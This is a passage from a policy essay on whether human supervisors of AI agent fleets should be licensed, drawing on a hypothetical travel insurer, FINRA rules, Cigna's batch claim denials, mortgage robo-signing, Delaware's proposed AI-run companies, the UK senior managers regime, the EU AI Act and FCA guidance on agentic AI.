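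A license also needs a rule about what its holder is responsible for. Sharma bases hers on the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The primary civil engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part he wasn't managing, assuming that the engineer in charge of it would catch any mistake. He argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers found instead that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma wants whoever gives final approval to an AI product to be responsible for all of it too, from the choice of data to the safety tests.

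Applying this to the insurer would stop managers, engineers and supervisors from blaming one another. But an engineer who seals drawings can check them first, while a supervisor can't inspect the model. She sees only the decision and the documents attached to it. A fair rule would hold her responsible for those and someone else for the rest.

Sharma would also judge AI engineers by the standard that courts apply to doctors, who are not liable just because a treatment failed. Other experts testify about whether the doctor did what competent colleagues do. Under that standard, a supervisor who read a claim properly and still got it wrong would not be liable. But the standard could also protect supervisors who approve claims without reading them properly. If supervisors across the industry spend three seconds on each claim, that is the custom, and a supervisor who is sued could find plenty of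 colleagues to testify to it. Written standards with a maximum workload would solve this, but the firms would probably want a say in writing them.

### Refusing an order

According to Sharma, a hospital can't demand that a physician see twice as many patients a day if that would compromise care, because the physician would be committing malpractice. She wants AI engineers to be able to refuse in the same way when a company tells them to cut corners.

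Suppose an insurer tells a supervisor to oversee 160 AI agents. If the job doesn't require a license, she can refuse, but the insurer can replace her with someone from accounting ten minutes later. If the job does require one, the insurer has to find another license holder, and anyone it asks would also risk losing their license by agreeing.

This is probably the best of the four premises because supervisors don't need to be frightened or unusually conscientious, they only need a good excuse. The excuse works better if the rule includes a number, since a manager can dispute a supervisor's claim that she feels rushed but not a legal limit of 80 agents.

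It also depends on how much the firm needs her. Sharma notes that AI engineers are in high demand and could get employers to pay for their malpractice insurance, which would give employers a reason to keep them out of risky situations. A claims supervisor on the night shift has less bargaining power, and a portable license helps her only if other firms are hiring. She would also benefit from something like the direct line to the regulator that Thomas wants for safety officers, so that she could report the order as well as refuse it.

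### FINRA's tests applied to agents that keep changing

A licensing law has to define who needs a license and which changes to an agent need a license holder's approval. FINRA's 2016 rule has a test for each, but both tests are unclear when applied to AI agents.

The night supervisor neither develops the agents nor directs their development, so the "primarily responsible" standard would not cover her. FINRA's older requirement for people who monitor an algorithm's performance fits her better, so a regulator copying FINRA would need both provisions.

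Even then, supervision and development can overlap. Say the agents keep rejecting claims for lost luggage because customers have no receipts. The supervisor tells one agent to accept bank statements instead, and the software saves her correction as a standing instruction for all 400. She has changed how the insurer will decide thousands of claims, so she was arguably developing the agents as well as supervising them.

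FINRA wanted someone who understood both the strategy and the code, but nobody at the insurer has the equivalent knowledge. The claims director knows the policies, an engineer knows the software tools, and an outside developer trained the model. The insurer could follow FINRA's approach to committees and designate one person who defines what the agents must do. The inspector would then have a name, but the designated person might be unable to tell whether the agents will do it. The insurer would also choose the person and could be tempted to pick someone junior.

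FINRA's test for a "significant modification" looks for changes to the logic in the code. GARP's *Who May Command* (2026), an essay from an association of risk managers about the legitimate command of AI, has a different test. It requires renewed authorization when an AI system's tools, data access, objective, environment or degree of autonomy changes. The two tests often give different results for the claims agents:

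| Change | FINRA's test | GARP's test |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may pay claims up to $2,000 without approval, up from $500 | Probably significant, if the limit is in the code | New authorization |
| The insurer connects the agents to its payment system | Probably not significant, because it is integration work | New authorization |
| The insurer rewrites the instructions on missing receipts | Unclear, because instructions affect the logic but may not count as code | None, unless the objective changes |
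| The model's developer replaces it with a new version | Unclear, because the insurer has not changed any code | None, because the model is not on the list |

Connecting an agent to the payment system lets it move money, yet FINRA's rule would treat this as a technician's job. The new model is more worrying because it could change every decision the agents make without clearly meeting either test.

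A regulator could instead have the insurer test what the agents do. After any change, the insurer would run them on 1,000 old claims and compare the results with the previous ones. Agents can decide the same claim differently on different days, so a few differences would be expected. If the results usually differ on about ten claims and now differ on 60, a license holder would have to review those 60 and sign off. This test would catch new models and new instructions, but it would miss new powers that the old claims don't exercise, so the regulator would still need something like GARP's list.

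FINRA also advises brokerages to track, test and approve changes too small to need a registered person. The insurer would need a similar process anyway, because it can't tell which changes are small until it has tested them.

### Restricted entry and higher costs

Licensing keeps people out of jobs, and license holders can use it to keep out competitors. A reader of *The AI Driver's Licence* predicted that politicians and pressure groups would use such licenses more to block business competition than to promote safety. In the Brookings essay, the former FCC chairman called a license a vehicle for "incumbent enrichment", though he was writing about licenses for companies.

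Sharma concedes much of this, noting that nearly a third of American workers are in licensed professions, that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, and that doctors have used their control of licensing boards to limit entry. She replies that licensing is still justified where customers can't judge the quality of the work. The insurer's customers can't, because they never see how it supervises its agents. To prevent abuse, she would put as many non-practitioners as practitioners on the board and let a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards. She also relies on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that exposed state licensing boards to antitrust claims, but her proposed board would be federal, so it isn't clear how much that ruling would help.

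She also argues that licensing individuals is better for competition than licensing companies, because a licensed engineer can leave a big company and start her own. Supervisors would benefit less, since few of them will found an insurance company.

The exam itself would cost little compared to supervisors' pay. Suppose each of the insurer's 21 supervisors earns $150,000 a year, spends 100 paid hours studying at $75 an hour, and takes exams that cost $500. The insurer would spend $168,000 once, compared to $3.15 million a year on pay. If the license made supervisors scarce and raised their pay by 10 percent, the insurer would spend another $315,000 every year. A regulator should therefore worry more about how many people can get the license than about the cost of the exam. It could offer the exam often and, as FINRA does with the SIE, let people take it before they have an employer.

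The exam also has to match the job. The FIA Principal Traders Group warned FINRA that a registration requirement unrelated to someone's role makes it harder to hire and keep people, and FINRA admitted that its 2016 rule might discourage some developers from working for its member firms. An exam on insurance claims and AI agents would probably discourage fewer good supervisors than one on general insurance law.

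### Compliant license holders

The insurer chooses which license holders to hire and may prefer the ones who don't ask questions. If there are thousands to choose from, it only needs to find 21 such people. This undermines the argument that a license helps supervisors refuse, since a firm can hire people who never refuse.

The usual reply is that the compliant supervisor also risks her license. That deters her only if she is likely enough to lose it. Suppose the insurer pays her an extra $10,000 a year for being easy to work with, and losing the license would cost her $200,000 in future earnings. If her chance of losing it is below 5 percent a year, she gains on average by taking the money. Sharma acknowledges that state medical boards lack the staff and money to monitor doctors properly and tolerate poor care as a result. She would fund the AI board generously and make its disciplinary process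 more transparent.

A register could make such people easier to catch if firms had to report approval times for each license holder. The regulator could then compare supervisors across the industry and first investigate anyone who approves claims in two seconds at one insurer after another. That would take much less work than investigating complaints one by one, but supervisors who knew about it could evade it by waiting 20 seconds before approving each claim.

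## The case that licensed supervisors would sign without reviewing

Critics of licensing expect most supervisors, including those who meant to read everything, to end up approving claims without reading them. The regulator's figures would not show the problem if a supervisor waited 20 seconds before approving each unread claim.

Their argument starts with the workload. The supervisor at the travel insurer has time to read only one decision in eight. Reading them all would mean filling eight seats instead of one, at about $5 million a year instead of $630,000, so the firm fills one. She can see the queue, so nobody has to tell her to stop reading.

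Approving is also easier than refusing. A supervisor who refuses an action has to give a reason, and her queue grows while she writes it. Approving takes one click, and a mistaken approval harms a customer who probably won't complain. If the firm also measures how fast its supervisors work, she has even less reason to slow down.

Once a licensed supervisor has approved a rejection, the firm can show the record of her approval to an inspector or a court as proof of supervision. Critics say the license does harm here, because an inspector who sees a licensed name on every rejection may not ask how the firm tested its software. The inspector would ask if it were clear that no human had looked at the rejections.

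If the critics are right, professionals who could lose their licenses can be expected to sign in bulk whenever they face this kind of workload, as some doctors, engineers and notaries have done.

### Cigna's medical directors

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The doctor should check the patient's records and the coverage policy, then use medical judgment. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, rejected claims in batches with an electronic signature, without opening the patients' files. An algorithm had picked out these claims because the test or treatment was not on Cigna's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said 50 claims took 10 seconds.

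Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One of them, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. One minute on each would have taken her about 2,000 hours, a full working year.

The counts for individual doctors come from an internal spreadsheet. Former Cigna doctors said the figures were total denials, and Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about them. The company called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment.

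The economics fit the critics' account. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that it would reject about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per rejected claim. Former executives said that a denial with a proper review could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the change would have lost money if the doctors had done the reviews. Cigna added the test. It also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

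Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal. At that rate, the travel insurer's supervisor could approve ten wrong rejections an hour and cause only one appeal every two hours, which someone else would probably handle.

The story came out partly because one of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was a physician. He received a letter with Dopke's signature refusing to pay $350 for a vitamin D test, and the vague wording made him suspicious. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision because he had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the blood draw, an outside reviewer found the test justified, and Cigna paid. By then the system had been running for more than a decade. A former executive said colleagues had thought it might be in a "legal gray zone" but the legal department had approved it.

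A U.S. House committee asked Cigna for documents that spring. In July 2023 patients filed a class action in California, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of it to continue. The patients sued the company, not the doctors who had signed.

Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built the system, said openly that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He argued that making doctors check each one would be an "administrative hassle" and that the system had saved billions of dollars. He may be right about the checking, since a doctor who glances at each mismatch adds little if the list is medically sound. But in that case, Cigna should have had to defend the list itself to a regulator. Instead, a doctor's signature on every denial allowed it to present the denials as individual medical decisions.

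### Mortgage robo-signing

In many US states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's house. Its employees swear affidavits about how much the borrower owes and which documents prove the debt. After the 2008 crash, banks had so many foreclosures that some employees signed these affidavits by the thousand without knowing whether they were true, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

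The signer who set off the scandal, Jeffrey Stephan, ran a document team at the mortgage company GMAC. He testified in the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010) that about 400 documents a day came in for his signature and that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 a month. A colleague had trained him for three days, without a manual. He compared the sums owed with GMAC's computer system and checked the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He didn't read the other paragraphs or look at the exhibits, and he wasn't in the room when his signature was notarized.

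Stephan said an affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At that speed, 400 documents would take at least 33 hours, so either most of them were much simpler or he was wrong about the time.

GMAC didn't pay Stephan by volume, and he believed he was following its procedures. So the signing without review that critics predict can happen even when an employer doesn't reward speed. Stephan signed without checking because he had 400 documents to get through and trusted that the outside lawyers who sent them had done the checking. His own staff only filled in blanks and stamped names.

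ProPublica collected testimony from other companies, and it was similar:

| Signer | What the testimony described |
|---|---|
| Beth Ann Cottrell, Chase | Had no personal knowledge of the documents, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge" |
| Erica Johnson-Seck, OneWest Bank | Spent at most 30 seconds on each document and relied on a contractor, Lender Processing Services, to check the facts |
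| Herman John Kennerty, Wells Fargo | Checked nothing except the dates |
| The foreclosure office manager at the law firm of David J. Stern | Didn't review the documents, and taught other employees to forge her signature |

A former legal assistant described the practices at the Stern firm, whose lawyer denied any misconduct.

Stephan was an ordinary employee, and nothing in his account of his training suggests that he needed a license. But the notaries around him did hold something like one. The state commissions notaries to confirm who signed a document, and it can revoke the commission. At the Stern firm, paralegals who acted as notaries often notarized documents before anyone had signed them. Lawyers, who can be disbarred, filed the papers in court. The notaries and lawyers had more to lose than Stephan did, but they didn't stop the bad affidavits.

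Stephan testified in a Florida case in December 2009 that his team did not verify the information, but the scandal broke only after Thomas Cox, a lawyer defending a Maine homeowner, questioned him the following June. GMAC's parent company, Ally, then halted evictions in 23 states, according to the ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. The attorneys general of all 50 states opened a joint investigation.

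In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, agreed to provide $20 billion in relief for borrowers and $5 billion in cash, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Landmark $25 Billion Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court*. They maintained that they had not foreclosed on anyone wrongfully. The companies paid for the settlement, but at least one individual went to prison: Lorraine Brown, who had run a subsidiary of Lender Processing Services that forged signatures on a huge scale. ProPublica found that GMAC kept relying on documents Stephan had signed even after the scandal broke.

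### Sealed plans and borrowed licenses

Engineers have also approved work they hadn't checked. Sharma's example is the Hyatt Regency walkways, which fell partly for that reason. In February 1979 the steel fabricator sent the engineering firm 42 drawings, including one that changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling and doubled the load on a connection. The firm returned them ten days later with its review stamp, though nobody had calculated whether the new connection would hold.

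Volume doesn't explain this case, because reviewing 42 drawings in ten days is possible. The engineers said that fabricators customarily designed such connections, so each side could assume that the other had done the calculation. Missouri revoked the licenses of the two responsible engineers only after the walkway had fallen, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

Some license holders don't work for the business that uses their name. In California, a construction company whose owner has no license can operate if a license holder agrees to act as its "qualifying individual". The law requires that person to supervise the work directly, and failing to do so is a misdemeanor and grounds for discipline. Some still charge a fee and never visit a site. A regulator is most likely to learn of this when a job goes badly and a homeowner complains.

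California also forbids anyone to qualify more than three firms in a year. That limit is easy to check, but it applies to firms, not building sites. Someone who qualifies three companies with 50 sites each complies with the limit but can't supervise all 150 sites.

Physicians have done something similar. In April 2019 the US Justice Department charged 24 people over a scheme to sell back, knee and wrist braces to Medicare patients. Telemedicine companies paid doctors to sign orders for the braces after a short phone call with the patient, or after no contact at all. The department put the losses at more than $1.2 billion. Most of the defendants were executives and owners of the companies, and only three were licensed medical professionals.

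These are only the cases that somebody discovered, so they don't show how common the practice is. Plenty of doctors and engineers presumably read what they sign, and newspapers don't report it. But the cases do show that a license isn't enough by itself, because Dopke and her colleagues had spent years earning theirs and signed faster than the mortgage clerks.

### What a name on the record is good for

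Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that people found out about these practices largely because the signers' names were on record. Cox could question Stephan because Stephan's name was on the affidavit that GMAC used against Cox's client. Reporters could compare Cigna's doctors because the company listed them by name with the number of claims each had rejected. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Legal Enforcement of the National Mortgage Settlement* traces the government investigations partly to sworn statements by the servicers' own employees. If software had rejected van Terheyden's claim without a signature, he would have had no doctor to suspect.

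The reply is a better argument for requiring a signer's name than for requiring a license. Cox needed only Stephan's name and the power to question him under oath. In both scandals, the signatures also misled people for years before they helped anyone, as courts accepted the affidavits and patients paid the bills.

Exposure also depended on luck. It took a stubborn lawyer, a patient who was a doctor, and former employees willing to talk to reporters. An agent fleet would leave far better records than paper affidavits, but Cigna had good records too, and they stayed inside the company. If Cigna had been required to send its monthly spreadsheet to the state medical boards, an official could have noticed a doctor with 60,000 denials in a month without waiting for a complaint. A license would give the official a way to act on that information.

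### Rules that define a real review

After each scandal, lawmakers and regulators tried to specify what the signer should have done. The 2012 mortgage settlement required servicers to have evidence for the facts they asserted, base sworn statements on the signer's personal knowledge, and set minimum standards for qualifications and training, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Federal and State Officials File Settlement with Nation's Five Largest Mortgage Servicers* (2012). The settlement also banned volume-based pay that encouraged haste, though GMAC hadn't paid Stephan that way.

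In most states, engineering boards let an engineer seal only work done under her "responsible charge", which roughly means that she directed it while it was under way. Carefully reading a stranger's finished plans may not be enough. A supervisor of AI agents would struggle to meet that standard, because she sees an agent's decision only after it is made. She could comply only by helping to write and test the agents' instructions, which few night supervisors do.

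The closest rules to her job are recent state laws on health insurance denials. They reserve decisions about medical necessity for licensed clinicians, and they differ in what they tell an inspector to look for:

- California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, says that an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue has to decide, and has to consider the patient's own history and circumstances.
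- Texas's Senate Bill 815, from 2025, bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part. The state's insurance commissioner can audit how they use such systems.
- Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

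An inspector can check compliance with the Texas rule by examining the software. For the Arizona rule, she has to find out how the doctor reached the decision, and for the California rule she has to do both. Cigna's old system would probably have broken all three, but it may well have broken older rules too. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped software output would find it hard to comply with the state's existing law, and California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim. In 2022 the states had standards for reviews but nobody checking whether the reviews took place.

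None of the three new laws sets a minimum time per claim or a maximum number of denials per doctor per day. FINRA's warning that merely opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it has the same weakness, because it doesn't define a sufficient review.

A minimum review time would be crude, but it would do more than the previous section's example of a clock-watching supervisor suggests. If Cigna's doctors had been required to keep each of those 300,000 claims open for 20 seconds, they would have needed almost 1,700 hours instead of 100. Skipping the review would have saved them less time, and a doctor who has to look at a claim for 20 seconds might as well read some of it.

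Nobody seems to have published figures showing whether the new laws work, and Arizona's is only five months old. The number of denials wouldn't be enough to show this, because it could also fall if insurers made their lists more generous. A better measure is how often the clinician disagrees with the software. If a doctor agrees with it 10,000 times in a row, either the software is extremely accurate or the doctor isn't reading the cases. To find out which, a regulator could have the insurer add some deliberately wrong rejections to the queue and count how many the doctor catches. The travel insurer could test its supervisor the same way for very little money, as long as a colleague cancelled any planted rejections she approved before letters went out to customers.

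### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

Delaware officials are considering letting AI agents run companies without requiring anyone to review their work. In June a state committee proposed a test program for such businesses (Spotlight Delaware, 2026), but as of November 19 no legislator had introduced the bill. Other states tend to notice Delaware's company law because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered there (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

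The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), managed by an AI agent working "without routine human supervision or intervention". An AIC could conduct any lawful business except banking. Each would have a single owner, called the member, and the program would last 30 months.

The draft doesn't quite require the company to have even one human, though news stories have described it as having only one. To join the test, the owner has to be an "entity", which the draft defines to exclude individuals, so the owner would be another company. The humans the draft requires on the owner's side are a point of contact, named in the owner's application, and a "member representative", who can act for the owner. Neither has to pass an exam or review what the agent does.

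The draft is much stricter about registered agents than about member representatives. Every AIC needs a registered agent in Delaware to accept legal papers on its behalf. The agent must already serve more than 50 ordinary companies and have a living person in its office during business hours. The Court of Chancery, the state's business court, could bar people from this work for misconduct, but the draft creates no such power over member representatives.

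Suppose the travel insurer moved its claims work into an AIC and the agent wrongly rejected 400 claims overnight. The AIC would have to pay the customers from its own funds, which the owner must keep above a minimum set by the Secretary of State. As long as the AIC had enough capital, the owner would be liable only if it had used the company for fraud or a willful violation of law, or had let it act outside its stated purpose when the owner knew or should have known. Carelessly rejecting travel claims would be within that purpose. The owner owes a duty of care to the AIC, but only the owner may sue in the AIC's name, so it would have to sue itself to enforce that duty.

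A licensing requirement for supervisors might not apply to companies in the program either, because the committee that admits them could exempt them from state licensing requirements if the agency responsible agreed.

One advantage of the plan is that nobody's signature would imply a review that hadn't happened. The agent would have to keep a signed record of each of its actions, and the owner would have to swear that it could shut the agent down. Officials could suspend the company on reasonable grounds, and customers would learn before any transaction that they were dealing with a test. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a legal identity makes an agent's conduct traceable and gives people someone to sue, and that without one the activity would move offshore. Neither is neutral, since Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's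 Secretary of State and would chair the committee, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership that is developing the framework.

The lawyer who drafted most of the bill told Spotlight Delaware that it is meant to protect owners from liability for what the AI does. Andrew Baker, a Berkeley law professor, thinks that protection is too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In October the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, James Comer, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI programs.

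The owner would have to keep the AIC's records for at least two years after the test ended, and state officials could inspect them at any time. The public could not see them, because the draft exempts the records that companies submit from Delaware's freedom of information law. A reporter looking for a record like Cigna's spreadsheet at an AIC would have to rely on a leak, and the AIC might have no former employees to ask.

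## The case for placing the duty on managers, firms or agents instead

Someone above the night supervisor at the travel insurer decided that one person should oversee 80 agents, and could reverse that decision. People who oppose licensing supervisors for this reason want the law to regulate whoever makes such decisions, or to regulate the agents directly. They would let the insurer hire any supervisor it considers competent.

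Existing rules and proposals differ on where to place the duty. The UK holds named senior managers responsible and mostly leaves the competence of other staff to the firm, and the EU will require firms to choose competent overseers. The UK's financial regulator and California officials also rely on licenses that firms and professionals already need. Several American proposals would license or register the AI itself.

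### Named managers in the UK

In 2013 a UK parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame for their banks' failures by claiming ignorance or saying that decisions were made collectively. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and covered most of the financial sector by 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets, runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

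A firm needs a regulator's approval before it gives someone a senior management function, such as chief executive or head of compliance. Its application must include a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person answers for. If the firm then breaks a rule in the manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager if it shows that they didn't take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. Managers may delegate, but under FCA guidance it matters whether they chose someone with the capacity and skill for the task and monitored the work.

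Below the senior managers, the firm itself must certify at least once a year that people in certain roles are fit for them. These roles include approving the use of a trading algorithm or a material change to one, and monitoring whether it still follows the rules. FINRA's 2016 rule covers similar work but requires an exam, while the UK regime relies on the employer's judgment. Most other staff only have to follow conduct rules, which require integrity and due skill, care and diligence.

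Suppose the travel insurer is British and its operations director is responsible for claims. An inspector looking into the 400 bad rejections can find his name in the statements of responsibilities without knowing which supervisor was on shift. She can ask him who approved a workload of 480 decisions an hour, how the insurer tested the agents, and whether he had seen logs showing approvals a few seconds apart. He can't easily blame the supervisor, because he gave the job to someone who had no time to do it.

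The duty is better placed on the director than on the supervisor. The director can add supervisors, slow the agents down or switch them off, and makes only a few such decisions a year, which leaves time to think about each one.

But the inspector can't tell him he broke a limit on agents per supervisor, because the regime doesn't have one. She has to show that a reasonable director would have staffed the night shift differently, which will be hard if most insurers staff it the same way.

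The supervisor herself would be subject to the conduct rules but probably wouldn't need a certificate. The regime has a certified role for people who approve trading algorithms but none for people who approve what claims agents do.

### Lighter certification in 2026

The regulators have spent this year making the regime cheaper for firms. FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) announced a first round of changes, which took effect in April and July:

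- Firms can issue certificates by email and fold the yearly check into staff appraisals.
- People with overlapping roles no longer need several certificates, which removes about 15 percent of certified roles.
- Firms have up to six months to tell the regulator about changes to a manager's statement of responsibilities.
- When a senior post falls vacant, a firm has 12 weeks to submit an application. It used to have 12 weeks to get one approved. The stand-in can stay until the regulator decides.

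The last two weaken the link between a named manager and a fleet of agents. The regulator has three months to decide, so a manager it hasn't approved could be responsible for the insurer's agents for almost six months. The period would usually be shorter, because the FCA recently decided about 95 percent of applications within two months. In the meantime, the stand-in has to follow the senior managers' conduct rules. An inspector might also find that the regulator's copy of a statement is months out of date and have to ask the firm for the current one.

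The second round would go much further. On October 22 the two regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, who perform about 261,000 certified functions, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The FCA estimates the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurance underwriters at Lloyd's of London, called for faster implementation (Recamara, *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*, 2026).

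Certification is a legal requirement, so Parliament has to act first. A bill now before it would remove certification and statements of responsibilities from the statute and let the regulators write their own rules on both (Simmons & Simmons, *SMCR+ View*, 2026). The regulators could then bring back some version of certification in their rulebooks. The bill would also let them accept a notification for some senior posts where firms now need approval in advance. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned about this change. The legislation was still a bill in early November, according to Salem and Borley's *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* (2026).

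Even if certification produced the whole saving, that would be about £1,650 a year for each certified person. The earlier estimate put the exam and study time for a licensed claims supervisor at a one-time cost of $8,000. Regulators who think an employer's own yearly check costs too much would probably not want to add an exam for night supervisors.

Defenders of the UK approach can reply that ending certification leaves the duty in place. The operations director would still have to show that he put capable people on the night shift, though both he and an inspector trying to prove otherwise would have fewer documents to rely on.

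### Reasonable steps when nobody approves each decision

Sheldon Mills, then an FCA executive, spent the first half of 2026 reviewing what AI will do to retail finance. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, describes five roles that a person can have as AI takes over more of the work. At the travel insurer they might look like this:

| Person's role | Who does what | At the travel insurer |
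|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | A clerk has it translate a hospital bill, then decides the claim |
| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | They work through a disputed claim |
| Consultant | AI compares options and recommends, the person decides | It suggests rejecting a claim, and the clerk agrees or doesn't |
| Approver | AI prepares actions, the person authorizes them | The supervisor clicks to approve each rejection |
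| Observer | AI acts within agreed limits, the person monitors results | Agents reject claims themselves, and she watches the totals |

The night supervisor is formally an approver, but at 480 decisions an hour she is closer to an observer, even though she still has to click to approve. Mills expects many firms to move much further from approving to observing by 2030, although he thinks few parts of finance will become entirely autonomous.

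He concluded that the senior managers' part of the regime still applies to these systems. The review drew on 140 written submissions, and no firm argued for changing who is accountable, though many were working out how to comply as they automated. The lack of objections is weak evidence that the regime works for agents, because firms have good reason to prefer a flexible test to a fixed number of staff.

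Mills also described where making managers accountable becomes difficult, in a passage that Simmons & Simmons summarize. When AI acts within set limits and people only monitor it, it's probably clear which manager is accountable. But that manager has less control over individual decisions and will find it hard to show that he took reasonable steps. Mills accepts that the FCA may sometimes be unable to identify anyone who had meaningful control.

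Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, makes the same objection in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*. He thinks the FCA has done little to clarify what it expects. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, points out that no senior manager has a prescribed responsibility for AI, so each firm decides for itself who answers for it. It also thinks widespread use of AI could engage the duties of many senior managers at once. At the travel insurer, the head of claims, the operations director and the technology chief could each say that the 400 rejections were mainly someone else's responsibility.

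The best reply is that a manager can take many reasonable steps without anyone reading every claim. The operations director can cap what agents may pay or reject, test them on old claims before each change, plant wrong rejections to see who catches them, and act on the results. These steps all leave records. He would have a better defense with an honest observer who checks samples carefully than with a supervisor who has approved thousands of claims unread. It is not yet clear whether the FCA agrees, or how many planted rejections the supervisor may miss before the director has to act.

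The FCA began giving guidance in October, when it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice that a committee of MPs had pressed for. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), firms should expect closer scrutiny and be ready to produce evidence. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* also expect enforcement, because the regulator found failings at more than 200 firms.

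### The EU's competent overseers

The EU's AI Act makes the firm, rather than a named senior manager, responsible for the competence of the people who oversee AI. The relevant rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores creditworthiness. A company that uses one must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The developer must build the system so that those people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), override its output and stop it.

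These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Travel claims are not on the list, which covers insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. A travel insurer in Paris could therefore appoint anyone as night supervisor, even after 2027.

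Under the EU AI Act, an inspector at a bank that uses an AI system to score loan applicants could ask who oversees the system, look at their training records and read the system's logs, which the bank must keep for at least six months. If the bank had assigned nobody, the violation would be easy to prove, and the fine could reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. If it had assigned someone incompetent, the violation would be harder to prove, because the Act has no exam or syllabus to measure that person against. The Act also sets no general ratio of people to systems.

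A fair criticism of "necessary competence" is that, like "adequate human oversight", it can't be measured. The reply is that one rule has to cover banks, schools and border posts, and no single exam would suit all of them. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that could fill in some of the detail.

The Act sets a minimum number of people in one case. When a system identifies someone at a distance by their face or another physical feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Because the minimum applies to each decision, faster software requires more reviewers. If the travel insurer needed two people to read each decision for a minute, 480 decisions an hour would take 16 reviewers on duty. A company would find it hard to evade such a rule by merging ten agents into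 one. But the rule would also remove most of the benefit of using agents, which is probably why the EU kept it for face recognition and similar uses.

### Authorizing the firm

A company needs authorization from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to do most financial business in the UK. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which the FCA published on November 24, covers how this requirement applies to AI agents, including personal agents, which act for consumers. Albu (2026) gives a full account in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*.

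Whether an AI agent needs authorization depends on what it does. A chatbot that explains that a customer's savings earn almost no interest may need no permission. If it moves the money to a better account, arranges a loan or makes an investment, the company behind it has to work out which of those activities need authorization, even if it calls itself a technology provider. The FCA also warned that some products will need permission at launch and others will come to need it later, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026). The regulator plans to keep assessing agents as they change, which partly answers the objection that an agent can become a different product a week after it is approved.

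Firms that already have permission, and their senior managers, stay responsible for compliance even when another company supplied the AI. They have to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and what controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. They should also prepare for customers who send their own agents. A travel insurer, for example, would have to work out whether it was dealing with an agent, what the customer had allowed the agent to do, and how she could get help if the agent mishandled her claim.

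An inspector could test much of this directly. She could have the insurer start 30 extra agents and see whether anyone noticed, or order it to shut down the fleet and time how long that took. She wouldn't need to know whether the supervisor had passed an exam. UK regulators can also attach requirements to a single firm's permission, so in principle they could require one insurer to keep a supervisor on duty for every 80 agents, without requiring those supervisors to be licensed. The November statement contains no such requirement.

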